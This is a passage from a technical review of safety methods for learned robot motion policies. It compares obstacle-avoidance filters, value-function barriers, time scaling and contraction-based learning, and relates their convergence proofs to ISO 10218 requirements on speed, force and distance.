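| Method | Distance from the unobstructed path (DTW) | Change in maximum curvature | Smallest distance to obstacle |
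|---|---|---|---|
| SDC | 99.9 | 21.3 | 0.34 |
| SDDC | 127.8 | 3.8 | 0.32 |
| Modulation | 199.4 | 9.7 | 0.34 |
| Repulsive potential field | 146.6 | 8.1 | 0.32 |

SDC stayed closest to the original path but made the sharpest turns, which fits poorly with the abstract's claim that the method avoids highly curved paths. The caption seems to swap the barrier strengths of SDC and SDDC, since they are reversed elsewhere in the paper. With both barrier strengths at 0.1, SDDC stays closer to the path than SDC (127.8 against 149.9) but passes closer to the obstacle.

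On a physical Franka arm, the method guided a plate past stacked cups in a dishwasher. The robot's distance model had to include the plate, which could otherwise hit the cups. In another test, people disturbed the arm at 10 and 21 seconds, and it returned to the undisturbed path after some oscillation. According to the paper, concave obstacles can trap the robot, a long time step can carry it into an obstacle, and a steep barrier can require unsafe speeds.

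Robots that share a workspace can often avoid each other by changing only their timing. Bakker and colleagues do this in simulations of two mobile robots by multiplying each policy's velocity by a positive factor s(t), which leaves the robot's path unchanged. To preserve convergence, the total of s(t) over time must grow without limit. They write that any positive factor is enough, but with s(t) = e^(−t) the robot never completes more than one second of the original motion, however long it runs.

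### Checking the rest of the path

Vats and colleagues consider the policy's whole future rollout from a state x. Let h(x) be the distance from x to the obstacle, negative inside it. Their value function V(x) is the smallest value of h along that rollout. If V(x) is not negative, the rollout never enters the obstacle.

If the policy is exponentially stable, with C and c from the exponential bound, a robot that starts at distance r from the goal stays within η of it after time ln(C·r/η)/c. With C = 1, c = 1 per second, r = 1 m and η = 1 cm, this time is 4.6 seconds. If there is no obstacle within η of the goal, the program can stop simulating at that time, and its result still holds for all later times. Convergence to the goal therefore helps to prove safety, but does not guarantee it alone.

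A filter then adds the smallest velocity u that satisfies

∇V·(f + u) ≥ −k·V,

with k > 0. As long as V is positive, it does not decrease along the policy's own path, so the filter does nothing. In a simulation where a spiral path narrowly passed an obstacle, the filter never intervened. An ordinary barrier based on h intervened in 4.1% of steps and modulation in 27.8%.

When V is negative, the inequality only makes V approach zero exponentially. Suppose the rollout would pass 8 cm inside the obstacle, k is 1 per second and the closest point is three seconds away. The smallest permitted correction would still leave the robot 0.4 cm inside. A safety margin around the obstacle can compensate for this error. Vats and colleagues also describe a stricter filter that adds a barrier on h.

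The stricter filter also handles head-on approaches, where modulation and ordinary barriers can stall. Standing still does not increase V, so the robot has to move sideways. When left and right are equally good, the method always picks the same side. This makes the velocity discontinuous, so the argument about the ring of starting states does not apply.

Vats and colleagues call their certificate the least conservative one, but this is true only among safe sets of the unfiltered policy. A filter that is allowed to stop the robot could also keep it safe in states where V is negative. Vats and colleagues also doubt the convergence proofs for modulation, which they say hold only for linear policies.

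On a Franka arm, they compared their filter with an ordinary distance barrier in three tasks. No run ended in a collision.

| Task | Correction begins before closest approach: value function / distance barrier | Jerk of the command (m/s³): value function / distance barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle to shelf | 2.12 s / 0.11 s | 163 / 460 |
| Pouring | 1.11 s / 0.12 s | 281 / 1,104 |
| Laying down a plate | 0.86 s / 0.12 s | 85 / 92 |

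Starting the correction early made the motion much smoother in two of the tasks. The tests checked only the position of the hand, so the elbow could still hit something. They also used a single spherical obstacle, and Vats and colleagues leave handling more than one to future work. The arm also avoided a sphere that a person moved by hand, but the proof assumes a stationary obstacle. If a policy's rollouts have no simple formula, a neural network may have to estimate V, and the network's errors weaken the guarantee.

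### Reaching the wrong place

Convergence proofs show that a policy's motion converges to its equilibrium, which may not be the position the task requires. If the camera estimates a cup's position 3 cm too far to the left, the robot converges to a point 3 cm from the cup, and a faster contraction rate gets it there sooner without reducing the error.

Contraction can also merge demonstrations that should stay separate. Suppose two demonstrations start 1 cm apart and pass an obstacle on opposite sides, ending up 30 cm apart after one second. With γ = 1 per second, a contractive policy can reproduce both only if α is at least 82. With a smaller α, the policy must deviate from at least one demonstration, and the average of the two paths runs through the obstacle.

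SCDS learns the average behaviour, which is useful when the demonstrations are noisy versions of one motion. When the demonstrations show different strategies, learning a separate policy for each is safer. Bakker and colleagues do this and choose a strategy before the robots start to move.

### What a safety assessment asks for

A safety assessment under ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, considers the robot together with its tool, its workpiece and the people nearby. Protective measures typically limit the robot's speed, its contact force or its distance from people, and a convergence proof does not bound any of these.

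Contraction can conflict with a speed limit. With α = 1, it requires a speed of at least γ times the distance to the goal, so a robot one metre away with γ = 2 per second must move at 2 m/s or more. Scaling the whole velocity down to the limit keeps the path and still brings the robot to the goal, but far from the goal the motion no longer contracts at the guaranteed rate. Limiting each joint's velocity separately changes the direction of motion, so the proof no longer applies.

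The force of a contact depends on the controller, the moving mass and the speed. Suppose a person holds the arm still while the planned motion continues. If the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 500 N/m, it pushes with 50 N once the plan is 10 cm ahead of the arm, and the force keeps growing with the gap unless something limits it.

Keeping a safe distance requires sensors and a known stopping time. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches at 0.5 m/s, and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to react and stop, the gap can shrink by up to 63 cm in that time. After such a stop, a policy of the form x' = f(x) can simply resume, but with SCDS the program must also pause the latent state, or the plan will keep advancing while the arm is stopped.
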